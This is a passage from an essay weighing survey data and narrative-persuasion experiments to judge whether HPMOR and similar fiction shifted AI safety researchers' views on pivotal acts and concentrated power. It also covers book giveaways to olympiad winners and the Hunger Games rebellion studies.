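HPMOR's readership is better documented, though mostly among people who aren't AI researchers. In LessWrong's 2013 survey of its users, 912 respondents (55.7%) had read all of it and 400 (24.4%) had come to the site through it. One user said they used the book to recruit people, telling anyone who finished it and wanted more to try LessWrong.

These figures are thirteen years old, and respondents who said they had read "all of it" had read only the chapters published by then. Yudkowsky didn't finish the book until 2015, so none of them had read the graveyard scene, the Unbreakable Vow or the chapters in which Harry takes over much of Dumbledore's authority. The survey was therefore too early to measure anything readers may have learned from the ending about taking control.

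A user analysed the previous year's survey by how people had arrived. Those who came through HPMOR were younger than the rest, averaging 24.5 years against 28.7, and more of them were students (52% against 37%). Their self-reported IQs were almost the same, 139.1 against 138.1. This comparison is probably sound, although the code that the user posted appears to compare the HPMOR group with itself. That would have produced two identical averages, and the user explained when asked that a search-and-replace had garbled the second group's name. The IQs themselves are more doubtful, because the two groups averaged about 13 points lower on a test (125.6 and 125.8). People may not describe themselves accurately, although different people may have answered the two questions.

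Another user compared the groups' politics, a topic closer to beliefs about power. The table also includes people who had been around since Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong existed.

| Group in the 2012 survey | People who answered | Libertarian | Liberal | Socialist | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,045 | 30% | 37% | 29% | 3.1% |
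| Came through HPMOR | 242 | 30% | 37% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Around since Overcoming Bias | 226 | 42% | 31% | 23.5% | 3.5% |

The people who came in through HPMOR had almost exactly the same politics as everyone else. They were no more libertarian than the rest, as we would expect them to be if the novel mostly attracted people who despise governments or taught its readers to despise them. The libertarians were concentrated among the people who had arrived before the novel existed. These results are only mild evidence against one way HPMOR might have influenced beliefs about power, because party labels are a poor guide to those beliefs. A libertarian might approve of a small team that ignores useless governments, but would presumably hate a singleton.

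A third comparison used four questions about reasoning, including one on the law of large numbers. People who arrived through HPMOR got 64% right, the Overcoming Bias veterans 74% and everyone else 66%. Yudkowsky wrote the book partly to teach reasoning. If it didn't improve readers' reasoning, it may seem unlikely to have taught them an unstated lesson about who should be in charge, though Harms would probably disagree, since he thinks readers absorb background assumptions more easily than anything they stop to examine.

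All these comparisons group people by how they arrived, not by whether they read the book. In the 2013 survey, 400 people came through HPMOR. Even if all of them had finished it, so had another 512 respondents, or 41% of those who came by other routes. If the book changed all its readers equally, comparing routes would miss much of the change.

### Open Philanthropy's survey

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI safety, surveyed 217 people who were working, or might work, to improve the long-term future. It invited people whom its staff or advisers expected to do a lot of good, so the respondents were much closer than LessWrong's users to the people who discuss AI strategy.

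Eli Rose, who analysed the answers, sorted people by how they first came across effective altruism or related ideas. The most common route was a friend, partner or relative. HPMOR had its own category, and LessWrong and HPMOR accounted for a somewhat larger share than in a much bigger survey of effective altruists that year. It was hard to separate the influence of a friend from that of a book. If a friend casually recommended HPMOR to someone who loved it and ended up on LessWrong, Rose counted the book, because anyone could have recommended it but "HPMOR has to be HPMOR". Open Philanthropy's respondents were about 21 on average when they first came across the ideas, and more than a quarter were 18 or younger.

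The survey also asked what had most helped people do good. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* puts Yudkowsky's works in the top group, along with those of Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer. Yudkowsky had also written hundreds of essays, so this doesn't show how much his fiction helped.

Respondents gave 20 to 30% of the credit to books, blog posts and other writing combined, and most of the rest to organisations. On the one measure where they could also credit people they had talked to, they gave about 15% to writing and 30% to those people. Conversation seems to have mattered about twice as much as reading, which is a reason to expect less influence from any one novel. But a respondent who met all those people because of HPMOR might have credited only the people.

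The answers also depended on how the survey asked the question. Respondents first named the most important influences on their lives, and later picked the most important from a list. In a sample of 50 people whom Open Philanthropy checked closely, about a fifth contradicted themselves by picking something they hadn't named earlier over something they had. Rose attributes this partly to the difficulty of the questions and partly to respondents being "humans filling out very long web forms". People who can't consistently say which organisation helped their career would presumably find it even harder to say whether a story's plot changed how they feel about governments.

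Rose also warns that the survey mostly collected success stories. Someone who tried HPMOR, found Harry insufferable and then avoided the community would not have received an invitation, so the results would miss anyone the book's attitude to power drove away. Even among those who stayed, organisations and writings associated with the rationalists tended to get more negative reactions than the others did.

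Neither these results nor the LessWrong figures cover beliefs about singletons, pivotal acts or concentrated power. A survey that did would have to describe particular actions, because "pivotal act" means different things to different people. One question could be whether a company with a safe and very capable AI should disable its rivals' chips if governments had failed to act, and whether the answer would change if an elected government did it instead. The survey would also need to cover which books people had read, and preferably when.

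### What readers say the book did to them

Alex Turner, who later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, describes HPMOR's effect on him in *Transcript*, the text of a talk he gave to computer science students at his old college. He says that as a student he chased things he didn't really want, such as a fancy car. The novel let him see through the eyes of somebody who cares about the whole world and tries to work out how to improve it. It also convinced him that he could learn to think better, which his psychology classes hadn't done.

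By his account, arguments rather than HPMOR changed his mind about AI. In 2014 he scrolled past an article about Musk's fear that AI could cause extinction, and rolled his eyes. In 2018 he looked for the best arguments on each side, decided that he had been completely wrong, and went on to write his dissertation about reducing the risk. HPMOR may deserve some indirect credit, since he thinks it improved his reasoning.

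Turner doesn't discuss who should control AI. He comes closest in a passage about working out, "without asking for permission", how he wants "the universe to look by the time I'm done with it". This sounds a lot like Harry and his world optimisation, but Turner means permission to think about what matters, and one of his main examples is how to help people who are starving. A person could slide from thinking without permission to acting without it, and a novel whose hero does both might make that easier, but nothing in the talk suggests that this happened to Turner.

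His early research looked for a way to limit how much an AI changes its surroundings, so that a machine designed to make as many paperclips as possible would make only a few thousand. He described this aim in a grant application, which the Long-Term Future Fund reproduced in *April 2019* (2019). An AI like that wouldn't take over the world on its own initiative, but he didn't address in the application the separate question of whether its owners should take over.

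Turner has also suggested that HPMOR may be the best way to make someone want to read Yudkowsky's essays, which can seem opaque at first. He gave his younger brother a custom-printed set before college. The reader who went from Harms's *Crystal* trilogy to Bostrom's work also started with fiction.

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's fan fiction has led many people to work on AI safety. He was among many who gently suggested to Yudkowsky that writing it might not be the best use of his time, and in September 2025 he wrote that they could hardly have been more wrong. He still meets bright MIT students who work on AI safety. If he asks them why in public, they mention their advisor, but "later in private they admit it was the fanfic". He jokes that the book probably got Yudkowsky a few billion dollars' worth of free labour. An index to his blog reproduces the passage under *Harry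 Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

Alexander doesn't say how many students told him this, and students who talk to him in private aren't a random sample. Still, his account is a good reason to suspect that surveys undercount fiction. Open Philanthropy is a major funder and knew who its respondents were, so some of them may have preferred to mention something more respectable than a Harry Potter story.

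The students, though, admit only that the book influenced their choice of career. Someone too embarrassed to say in public that a fan fiction novel got them into AI safety would probably be even less willing to say it persuaded them that a small team may take drastic action without asking anyone. Their silence about that is therefore at most weak evidence that the book didn't persuade them, and it isn't evidence that it did.

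A book can also change how common a belief about power is in a community without changing anyone's mind, by attracting people who already hold certain views. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of a community's 100 members approve of pivotal acts, and a novel then attracts 50 new people, 20 of whom already approved. Approval rises from 20% to 27%. The politics of HPMOR arrivals in 2012 don't suggest that the book recruited unusual people in this way, but nobody asked them about pivotal acts.

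### Books for olympiad winners

Some people in the community were so impressed by HPMOR's record of bringing people in that they started giving away copies. In 2019 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to effective altruist projects, recommended spending $28,000 on copies for about 650 participants in two international mathematics olympiads. The manager who argued for the grant wrote that many of the community's top people had come in through the book, including some of that round's grant recipients and some of the people choosing them. He thought that it showed scientific thinking from the inside and that its characters care about humanity's future and act on that concern, but he didn't mention what they do to their opponents.

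A critic replied that there was little reason to think buying the books was a better use of the money than other ways of reaching the same students. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, a private donor paid for the books before the Centre for Effective Altruism had decided whether to approve the grant.

Mikhail Samin ran a separate and much larger effort in Russia. He crowdfunded a print run of 21,000 copies, each in three hardback volumes, and from December 2022 his group sent copies to olympiad winners who asked for them. Samin (2025) reports in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* that by January 2025, 1,500 winners in mathematics, computer science, physics, biology and chemistry had received copies, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. Another 2,126 copies had gone to libraries.

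The organisers hoped that talented students would enjoy the book, pick up some of its values and then respond to emails about careers that do good, but hardly any such emails were sent. The group once told some of the younger winners about a fellowship, and a couple became fellows. Samin was looking for a Russian speaker to contact the rest about the risks of AI. On LessWrong, where he also posted *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, a reader objected that the plan "screams 'cult tactic'". Samin answered that he wanted capable people to learn about the problem and be able to work on it if they chose to.

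One commenter thought the book mattered less for its insights than as a fun way into nearby ideas. Samin agreed that most of its impact comes from that attraction, "not from what the book itself communicates". He has sent out thousands of copies, partly at his own expense, so he had reason to think highly of its contents. If he is right, these readers' beliefs about power will depend mostly on whom they meet and what they read next.

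In 2026 the organisers published feedback from the winners in *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR*. More than half of those who rated the book gave it 10 out of 10. The raters had asked for a copy and chosen to rate it, so olympiad winners in general may like it less. The ratings also don't measure whether readers approve of what Harry does.

The group still had 5,500 copies, which it could use to get much better evidence than ratings. It could tell the next thousand winners who ask for the book that a random half of them will get it now and the rest in a year. Six months later it could ask all of them whether a company should ever disable its rivals' AI, along with enough other questions to disguise the purpose. If everyone answered, a rise in approval from 20% to 27% would probably be detectable. Some of the people waiting would read the book online, which would shrink the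 difference, and few of the students would be AI researchers yet. But all of them would have asked for the book, so a difference in their answers would be hard to attribute to the kind of person who chooses to read HPMOR.

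## How much a story changes beliefs, and for how long

People can be wrong about whether a novel changed them, so psychologists give a story to a randomly chosen part of a group and compare those people's beliefs with everyone else's. They call the changes they find narrative persuasion. The participants are often students, and the stories are mostly about health or prejudice, apart from a few experiments on rebellion, weapons and robots. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about AI researchers, but they give an idea of how large such effects usually are.

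### How a story could change someone's mind

A novel might follow a small team fighting a danger that every government has ignored. A reader absorbed in it pictures the scenes, worries about the team and forgets the room around them. Psychologists call this state transportation. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, measured it by asking readers to rate fifteen statements from 1 to 7, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". They suggest that transported readers temporarily lose touch with some of what they know about the real world, including facts that contradict the story.

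Such readers also argue back less. Someone who reads a leaflet on why to stop smoking can tell that it is meant to persuade them, and may start thinking of objections. A novel's reader may not notice any attempt at persuasion, and has less attention to spare for objections. *You don’t have to tell a story!* points out that they also have a reason not to look for objections, because arguing with a story spoils the fun. To object in this example, the reader would have to stop in the middle of a chase and ask whether governments really ignore dangers like this one.

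The reader may also identify with a member of the team. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, explain that closeness to a character creates trust, which makes people more willing to accept views they would normally dispute. People judge an essay partly by whether its writer seems reliable, but in a novel they can come to trust the hero instead, even if the hero has no qualifications.

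At first, the reader has a reason to discount the idea that governments ignore this sort of danger, because they know it came from a novel. Weeks later, they may remember the idea but forget where it came from. Their belief in it can then grow stronger without any new evidence, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. This probably happens only occasionally, since people rarely mistake a whole plot for history. *Memory of fictional information* (2023), a theoretical paper, proposes that memory mostly keeps fact and fiction apart but still allows fiction some influence.

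Being absorbed in a plot might also protect readers from some errors. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* raises the possibility that people who are busy working out how events fit together take in fewer incidental details. If so, a novel might be more likely to teach readers the assumptions its plot depends on than an incidental error such as a wrong date. Novels about a small team that saves the world usually depend on the assumption that governments are ineffective.

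### A murder and an iceberg

Green and Brock ran four experiments with students. In the first three, everyone read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story based on a real case in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. Nobody in the story argues for a policy. The students then answered questions about how common such killings are, whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised, and whether people get what they deserve.

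The more transported half of the readers tended to give answers that fitted the story better. In the first experiment, with 97 students, they scored about 96 out of 120 for wanting to restrict patients, against 87 for the less transported half. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, as did several others, but the pattern was clear when Green and Brock combined the three experiments. In the second experiment, they asked students to reread the text and circle anything that rang false. The more transported half drew about four circles each, and the others more than ten.

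This fits the idea that transportation makes readers less critical, but the cause could also run the other way, since a reader who keeps noticing false notes will find it hard to get absorbed. People who already fear violence may also get more absorbed in a story about a murder, which is the same selection problem that makes HPMOR's readers hard to interpret. Green and Brock tested for this with 50 other students, whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks before the reading. Those beliefs didn't predict transportation, but 50 people are too few to rule it out.

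The fourth experiment provides better evidence about causes. Students read "Two Were Left", in which a boy and his dog are starving on an ice floe and neither can bring himself to kill the other. Comparison groups read an unrelated story or nothing. On a seven-point scale of beliefs about topics such as loyalty and friendship, the story's readers averaged 4.75 and the comparison groups averaged 4.50.

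Green and Brock also told some readers to look for words too hard for a nine- or ten-year-old. These readers were less transported, and their beliefs moved less (4.65, against 4.86 for those who read normally). This suggests that distracting people from a story weakens its effect. But the distracted readers also remembered the story slightly less well, and the gap in beliefs was no longer statistically significant after one of the two adjustments for this difference in memory.

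In all four experiments, Green and Brock told some students that the story was fact and others that it was fiction. In the third, they told another group that it was a doctor's dream. The label made no consistent difference to the students' beliefs. Many students in the earlier experiments had forgotten the label by the end, so in the fourth everyone had to circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before they started. The label still made no difference. Yudkowsky's objection to fictional evidence assumes that people can be influenced by stories they know are invented, and these results support that assumption. However, both stories were fairly realistic, and readers might treat a story about wizards differently.

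### False facts

In Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), *Learning Facts From Fiction*, people read short stories that mentioned true and false claims about the real world, then took a general knowledge test. They used the stories to answer the questions, and some gave wrong answers that people who haven't read the stories rarely give. Rereading the stories strengthened the effect. The participants knew they were drawing on the stories, but reading a false claim also made them more likely to think they had known it before the experiment.

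Much the same thing seems to have happened to Harms when he told a stranger that Disney doesn't own Disney World. He could correct that mistake by looking it up, but nobody can look up whether a company that had disabled all its rivals would later give up its power. If a novel gave someone a false impression about that, the mistake might last much longer.

### How large the effects are

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined 37 studies of beliefs with 7,376 participants. It found an average correlation of 0.17 between seeing or reading a story and holding the beliefs it supports, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The average correlations were 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, though only five studies measured behaviour.

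If every study had measured the same effect, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on beliefs (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) would run from about 0.15 to 0.19. Different stories surely have different effects, so the real uncertainty is larger. Braddock and Dillard found mixed results when they checked whether it mattered that a story was fictional.

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is a newer meta-analysis of randomised experiments from 2009 to 2020. It covers films, television, radio and podcasts, but not books. Its main analysis uses 63 comparisons between people who got a story and people who got no message or an unrelated one. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another.

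| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 |
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| How important an issue seems | 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.46 |
| What people think others do or approve of | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.30 |
| All outcomes | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 |

An effect of 0.24 would move someone from the middle of a group to a position ahead of about 59% of it. Suppose that researchers' opinions of pivotal acts follow a bell curve, and that the 20% above some point on it approve. A shift of 0.24 would raise approval to about 27%. Braddock and Dillard's correlation for beliefs corresponds to a shift of about 0.35, which would raise approval to 31%. A change of that size would matter in a small field, but most researchers would still disapprove.

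These averages could be too high. Researchers often don't publish disappointing results, especially from small studies, so the small studies that do appear tend to show suspiciously large effects. Rahmani and colleagues looked for this pattern and found almost no relationship between a study's size and its result, which is reassuring. But they probably inflated the average by recording only the size of the change when it wasn't clear which way a story should push people. This meant that random changes in either direction counted as persuasion.

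The setting seems to matter too. The average effect was 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.30), so the field experiments alone don't clearly show that stories have an effect. Someone reading HPMOR at home is more like a participant in a field experiment, but they chose the book and are presumably enjoying it, unlike many participants in experiments.

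Rahmani and colleagues add that few experiments have found a story that changes people's values broadly. When a story does change people's minds, it is usually about the particular issue in the story. By analogy, a novel might make someone more pessimistic about governments' handling of AI without making them more favorable toward unaccountable power in general.

People in the AI safety community also read many essays, so it matters whether stories persuade better than non-fiction with the same message. Harms and Underwood expect that they often do, but the evidence is weak. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 comparisons. Stories were more persuasive by 0.23 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.60, so they might have no advantage.

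Oschatz and Marker, who also had 14 studies, put the immediate advantage at 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24). For beliefs alone it was close to zero, at 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.17). *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which combined 25 studies, reports a small correlation of 0.063 overall and no significant effect for stories in print. In Oschatz and Marker's studies, however, print did at least as well as audio and video.

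Stories may influence what people are willing to do more than what they believe. Another meta-analysis, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude*, links statistics with beliefs and attitudes, and stories with intentions, which it treats as more emotional. If that's right, an essay might be better than a novel at convincing a researcher that somebody will soon build a dangerous AI, but a novel might be better at making the researcher ready to act. This resembles Underwood's suggestion that novels radicalise people who already agree.

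Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the main advantage of stories is that people choose to watch them. Harms made a similar point about thrillers and dry non-fiction.

### Whether the effects last

*Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) provides the best-known evidence that a story's influence can grow. In the study, 58 people in Cologne read a 19-page story about a student whose kidnapping turns out to be a prank by his friends and parents. The characters make 16 claims about the real world, half of them false, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Another 23 people read an excerpt from an unrelated novel. Half of the participants rated their agreement with the claims immediately, on a nine-point scale, and the other half did so two weeks later.

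Reading a false claim lowered belief in the truth by 0.34 points among people who answered immediately and by 0.61 points among those who answered after two weeks. Appel and Richter interpret the larger drop after two weeks as a sleeper effect, in which readers had forgotten that the claims came from fiction, but they acknowledge that they didn't test this explanation directly.

The growth is also less certain than the paper's title suggests. The study compared two separate groups of only 29 people each, so it did not track anyone's beliefs over time. Judging by Appel and Richter's standard errors, a gap as large as that between 0.34 and 0.61 would occur by chance about one time in seven. Their significant result compares false claims with true ones, and over a third of it comes from the true claims, which the later group believed slightly more firmly.

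In an experiment reported in *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) found that stories about climate change had small effects on several of readers' important beliefs and attitudes immediately after reading. A month later the effects were no longer statistically significant. They may not have disappeared completely, because a small effect can become undetectable after losing only part of its strength.

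The meta-analyses suggest that effects usually fade but can last for months. In Rahmani and colleagues' data, the average effect was 0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) when researchers measured it immediately and 0.20 (0.03 to 0.36) when they measured it a week to two years later. The difference isn't significant, but the two averages come mostly from different studies, with different stories and settings. Studies that measure both short-term and long-term effects are better evidence, and almost all of them show a decline, although some found effects after more than a year.

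Oschatz and Marker included only studies that measured people both immediately and later, usually within six months. The advantage of stories over non-fiction hardly changed, from 0.14 immediately to 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) later. The effects of both kinds of message on beliefs could still have faded by the same amount. A test found no clear sign of publication bias, but with 14 studies it could easily have missed it. Nearly all the studies were about health.

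Gradual fading therefore seems the best guess for most stories. Appel and Richter's result may differ partly because of the kind of belief they studied. In the two weeks after reading that exercise weakens the heart, hardly anyone discusses the claim, so nothing corrects it. People often hear about climate change, however, and what they hear may soon outweigh a short story. Someone who joins the AI safety community will also hear a lot about who should control AI. Those conversations could sustain an impression from a novel if their new friends favour pivotal acts, but the impression might not last a month if their friends object.

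### Whether knowledge, analysis or warnings protect readers

AI researchers tend to be clever people who like arguments, but this may not make them better at resisting a novel's influence. In Green and Brock's experiments, people who scored high on "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys thinking, were persuaded just as much as people who scored low, and circled about as many false notes in the story. Appel and Richter also found that need for cognition gave no protection against false claims. Enjoying analysis may not help much if nothing in the story prompts the reader to start analysing.

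Knowing the right answer doesn't necessarily protect people from a story's errors. In an experiment in *Creating illusions of knowledge* (Fazio and colleagues, 2013), people first answered general knowledge questions, including, according to *More than true or false*, "What is the largest ocean in the world?" Two weeks later they read stories that contained plausible errors about the same facts, then answered the questions again. Some now gave the story's wrong answer to questions they had previously got right, even ones they had answered with the highest confidence rating. The errors influenced people's answers as much when they had known the fact as when they hadn't.

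Prior experience of a story's subject also seems to make little difference to how much it persuades people. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man attending a reunion of his college fraternity. Appel and Richter, summarising that experiment, say the story persuaded people with and without prior experience of its topic.

In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio found that warning students beforehand that stories contained errors didn't make them rely on the stories any less. Simpler stories, which should have left students more attention for spotting mistakes, didn't help either. Making students press a key whenever they noticed an error helped, but didn't solve the problem completely. Readers later repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed, according to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the research.

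LessWrong's rule against generalising from fictional evidence and the preface to HPMOR are both warnings of this kind. These experiments suggest that neither would have much effect while someone is reading. People reading a long novel for fun rarely stop to flag each doubtful claim about institutions. The rule might work better afterwards, when someone writing an essay about strategy has time to ask where an assumption came from.

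Most of these tests used students, several covered only trivia, and little depended on the answers. A researcher who has debated pivotal acts for five years has had far more chance to notice a bad assumption than a student in an hour-long experiment. The experiments are good evidence that intelligence doesn't automatically protect people from being misled by fiction, but weak evidence that experts stay misled about questions they argue over at work.

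### From one short story to years of reading

Appel and Richter's story had about 6,300 words, so HPMOR is roughly a hundred times as long. Many people in the community have also reread HPMOR and have read dozens of other novels since childhood. Whether all this reading has a very large total effect depends on how quickly each effect fades.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody reads one novel a month that favours bold individuals, and each novel shifts their beliefs by 0.2 standard deviations. If half of the total effect fades before the next novel, the total after each one is 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, never passing 0.4. If only a tenth fades each month, the total keeps climbing towards 2. In general, the limit is the effect of one novel divided by the fraction that fades between novels. A total of 2 would mean that the average reader favours bold individuals more than about 98%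 of non-readers do, which is hard to believe. We can't tell from the existing experiments which rate is closer to the truth.

Real effects probably also shrink with repetition, since someone who has read nine novels about a lone genius will learn little from a tenth. Marsh and colleagues did find that rereading a story strengthened its effect, but they tested memory for facts, and repetition can help people learn a fact without making their politics more and more extreme. Novels in which seizing power corrupts people, such as Tolkien's, also push readers' beliefs the opposite way.

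Researchers have also compared people who watch a lot of television with people who watch little. Appel and Richter cite many studies that link television violence with fear of becoming a victim. These studies cover years of exposure, which experiments can't easily do, but frightened people may stay at home and watch more television. Long-term studies of HPMOR readers would have the same problem.

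### How many researchers a trial would need

A trial could randomly give some AI researchers a story about taking control and others an unrelated story, then ask everyone about power. To work out how many people it would need, the first step is to convert Braddock and Dillard's correlation r into a difference d in standard deviations:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

For r = 0.17, d is 0.34 / 0.985, or about 0.35. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/d² people for the trial to have 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual significance threshold. Without rounding d, that comes to about 135 people per group, or 270 altogether.

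That figure is optimistic. If the true effect is 0.2, roughly what Rahmani and colleagues found after a delay, each group needs 400 people. If it is 0.11, as in their field experiments, each group needs about 1,300. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by d squared.

A trial that enrolled all 217 respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey would still have been too small for the optimistic case. There is no agreed count of AI safety researchers, partly because it is unclear whether to include policy staff and students. If there were 2,000, a trial with 800 participants would need two-fifths of the field to read a story and fill in a questionnaire.

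Asking people about their beliefs before they read would let the trial use fewer people, because each person's earlier answer predicts much of their later one. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.7, the trial would need only about half as many people, so 400 might be enough instead of 800. But asking researchers about pivotal acts and then handing them a story about one would make the trial's purpose fairly obvious. The organisers could hide the questions in a longer survey a few weeks earlier.

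The trial also couldn't use HPMOR, because so many participants would already have read it. It would need a new or little-known story, probably a short one. The result would show whether one more story changes the minds of people who have already read a great many, but it would be much weaker evidence of how HPMOR affected them at nineteen.

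## Experiments on stories about rebellion, weapons and machines

Experiments with stories about a murder or a kidnapping roughly show how much fiction can change people's views, but it might affect views about seizing power differently. A few experiments used material closer to that subject, including films about rebels who fight a tyrant, questions about weapons that choose their own targets, and a film about a helpful robot. The participants were students or ordinary adults, not AI researchers.

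### Rebels against the Capitol

In *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), the political scientists Jones and Paris tested whether dystopian fiction makes people more willing to justify drastic political action. Their main example was *The Hunger Games*, Suzanne Collins's series about a country whose rich Capitol forces children from poor districts to fight to the death on television. Participants read about 1,700 words from the start of the first novel and watched nearly 18 minutes of clips from the films. In the first clip, the heroine, Katniss, takes her little sister's place in the games. In the last, people she has inspired bomb a government dam.

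Afterwards they rated how far various actions are justified if people think a government is unjust, on a slider from 0 (never) to 100 (always). A comparison group answered the same questions without seeing a story first. Jones and Paris ran this comparison three times, and each time added another group:

- In April 2015, 272 adults from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks, saw *The Hunger Games*, a similar series called *Divergent*, or nothing.
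- From December 2015, 408 students at 28 American colleges saw *The Hunger Games*, violent scenes from the *Fast & Furious* films, or nothing.
- In spring 2016, 293 students at one university saw *The Hunger Games*, news of real protests in Thailand, or nothing.

The table combines the three experiments and shows the average answers of the 550 people who saw either *The Hunger Games* or nothing.

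| Action against an unjust government | Saw nothing | Saw *The Hunger Games* | Difference (before rounding the averages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 | −1 |
| Property damage | 28 | 34 | +6 |
| Cyberattacks | 30 | 34 | +5 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 | +6 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 | +7 |

The story didn't change approval of civil disobedience, which most people already found fairly acceptable. It raised approval of every more drastic form of action, though the average ratings stayed much closer to "never" than to "always". Judging by its p-value, the shift for armed rebellion was at least a quarter of a standard deviation, about the size of the effect Rahmani and colleagues found for attitudes in general. *Divergent* raised approval of armed rebellion by 10 points, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on one unusually stirring series.

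In the first experiment, the average position of the slider moved by about eight points, which could happen if everyone moved it a little or a few people moved it a lot. In a popular account for The Critical Flame, *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real-World Radicalism*, Jones and Paris write that viewers were "8 percentage points more likely" to say that such acts could be justifiable, which sounds as if eight more people in every hundred switched from no to yes.

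### Violence, news and an unhappy ending

Jones and Paris used clips from *Fast & Furious* to test whether any exciting violence would have had the same effect. They report in Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research, that viewers of these clips were not significantly more willing than the no-story group to support violent action. However, the clips lasted less than six minutes, and students found them much duller than *The Hunger Games*, rating their interest at 29 out of 100, against 54, and how inspired they felt at 11, against 37. The comparison makes it unlikely that violent images are enough by themselves. It doesn't show that the politics of *The Hunger Games* made the difference, because a gripping film about something else might also have worked.

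The Thai news was a closer match in length and amount of violence. Students who had seen *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest at 30 and armed rebellion at 29, while those who had seen the news rated both at 23. Jones and Paris suggest that people may be more willing to draw political lessons from an imaginary world than from factual reporting.

A simpler explanation is that the novel and the articles portrayed the governments differently. Collins leaves no doubt that the Capitol is evil. The articles about Thailand said that voters had elected the government, that it still had a lot of support in the countryside, and that the opposition was strongest among the urban elite and middle class. A reader could reasonably conclude that armed rebellion was a bad idea in Thailand. A fairer test would compare the novel with a true story about an obvious tyrant, or with a novel in which both sides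 have a point.

In the Thai experiment, Jones and Paris also asked how effective various actions are as a response to injustice. This question may be more relevant to pivotal acts, because people who favour them mostly argue that nothing milder would work. Students who had seen *The Hunger Games* rated the effectiveness of violent action at 41 out of 100, compared with 38 for those who had seen nothing and 33 for those who had seen the news. Only the difference between the *Hunger Games* and news groups was statistically significant. There is therefore little evidence that seeing the story alone made students think violence works, although the comparison with students who had seen nothing included 150 people and could have missed a modest effect.

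Participants also saw only part of Collins's story. In the last book, the rebels win and their leader, President Coin, proposes another Hunger Games with the Capitol's children, so Katniss kills her. Readers of the whole series therefore get a strong warning about giving power to their own side, but the clips ended while the rebels were still heroes. The experiment couldn't have detected whether finishing the series makes people warier of rebel leaders.

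### How solid the result is

Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought Jones and Paris wanted. When asked what they thought the study was for, only 2 of 973 guessed one of its hypotheses, and another 52 came fairly close. The main result also held among people who answered three quiz questions correctly and so had probably paid attention.

The experiment with 28 colleges has a more serious problem. It ended with 104 students in the *Hunger Games* group, 136 in the *Fast & Furious* group and 166 in the group that saw nothing. If everyone had an equal chance of joining each group, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. The groups with more to read and watch were smaller, so it looks as if some students got bored and left. They took part online for a chance to win a gift certificate, which gave them little reason to finish. Those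 who stayed to the end of *The Hunger Games* may have liked rebels more to begin with, and random assignment can't correct for that.

In the university lab experiment, where the groups were almost equal in size, students who saw *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest and armed rebellion about 5 points higher than those who saw nothing, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, where the groups were also fairly even, both differences were about 8 points and significant. A real effect of 5 to 8 points would explain all of these results, but the evidence is weaker than three successful experiments would provide.

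Jones and Paris tested only for increases, which makes it easier for a result in the expected direction to count as significant. They also left out anyone who skipped a question about which actions are justified. Hardly anyone on Mechanical Turk skipped one, but about a fifth of the students in the *Hunger Games* and no-story groups did. Leaving them out would distort the result if the story influenced who skipped. Everyone answered straight after watching, so the experiments didn't measure how long the effect lasted.

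Most people in the AI safety community have already read plenty of novels about rebels, so it matters whether one more would affect them. Familiarity with *The Hunger Games* didn't seem to weaken the clips' effect. The estimated effect on approval of violent action was about 8 points among people who already knew the series and 2 among those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People who already knew the series also approved more of violence whether or not they saw the clips. That might be a lasting effect of the books, or the books might appeal to people who like rebellions.

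### Justifying a revolt and approving of control

A reader who sympathises with Katniss approves of weak people using force against a government that murders children. A company that melts its rivals' GPUs would be the world's strongest actor, using force against people who may have done nothing wrong yet. Being ready to approve of Katniss's rebellion could even make someone less likely to approve of the company's attack, since the company might remind them of the Capitol.

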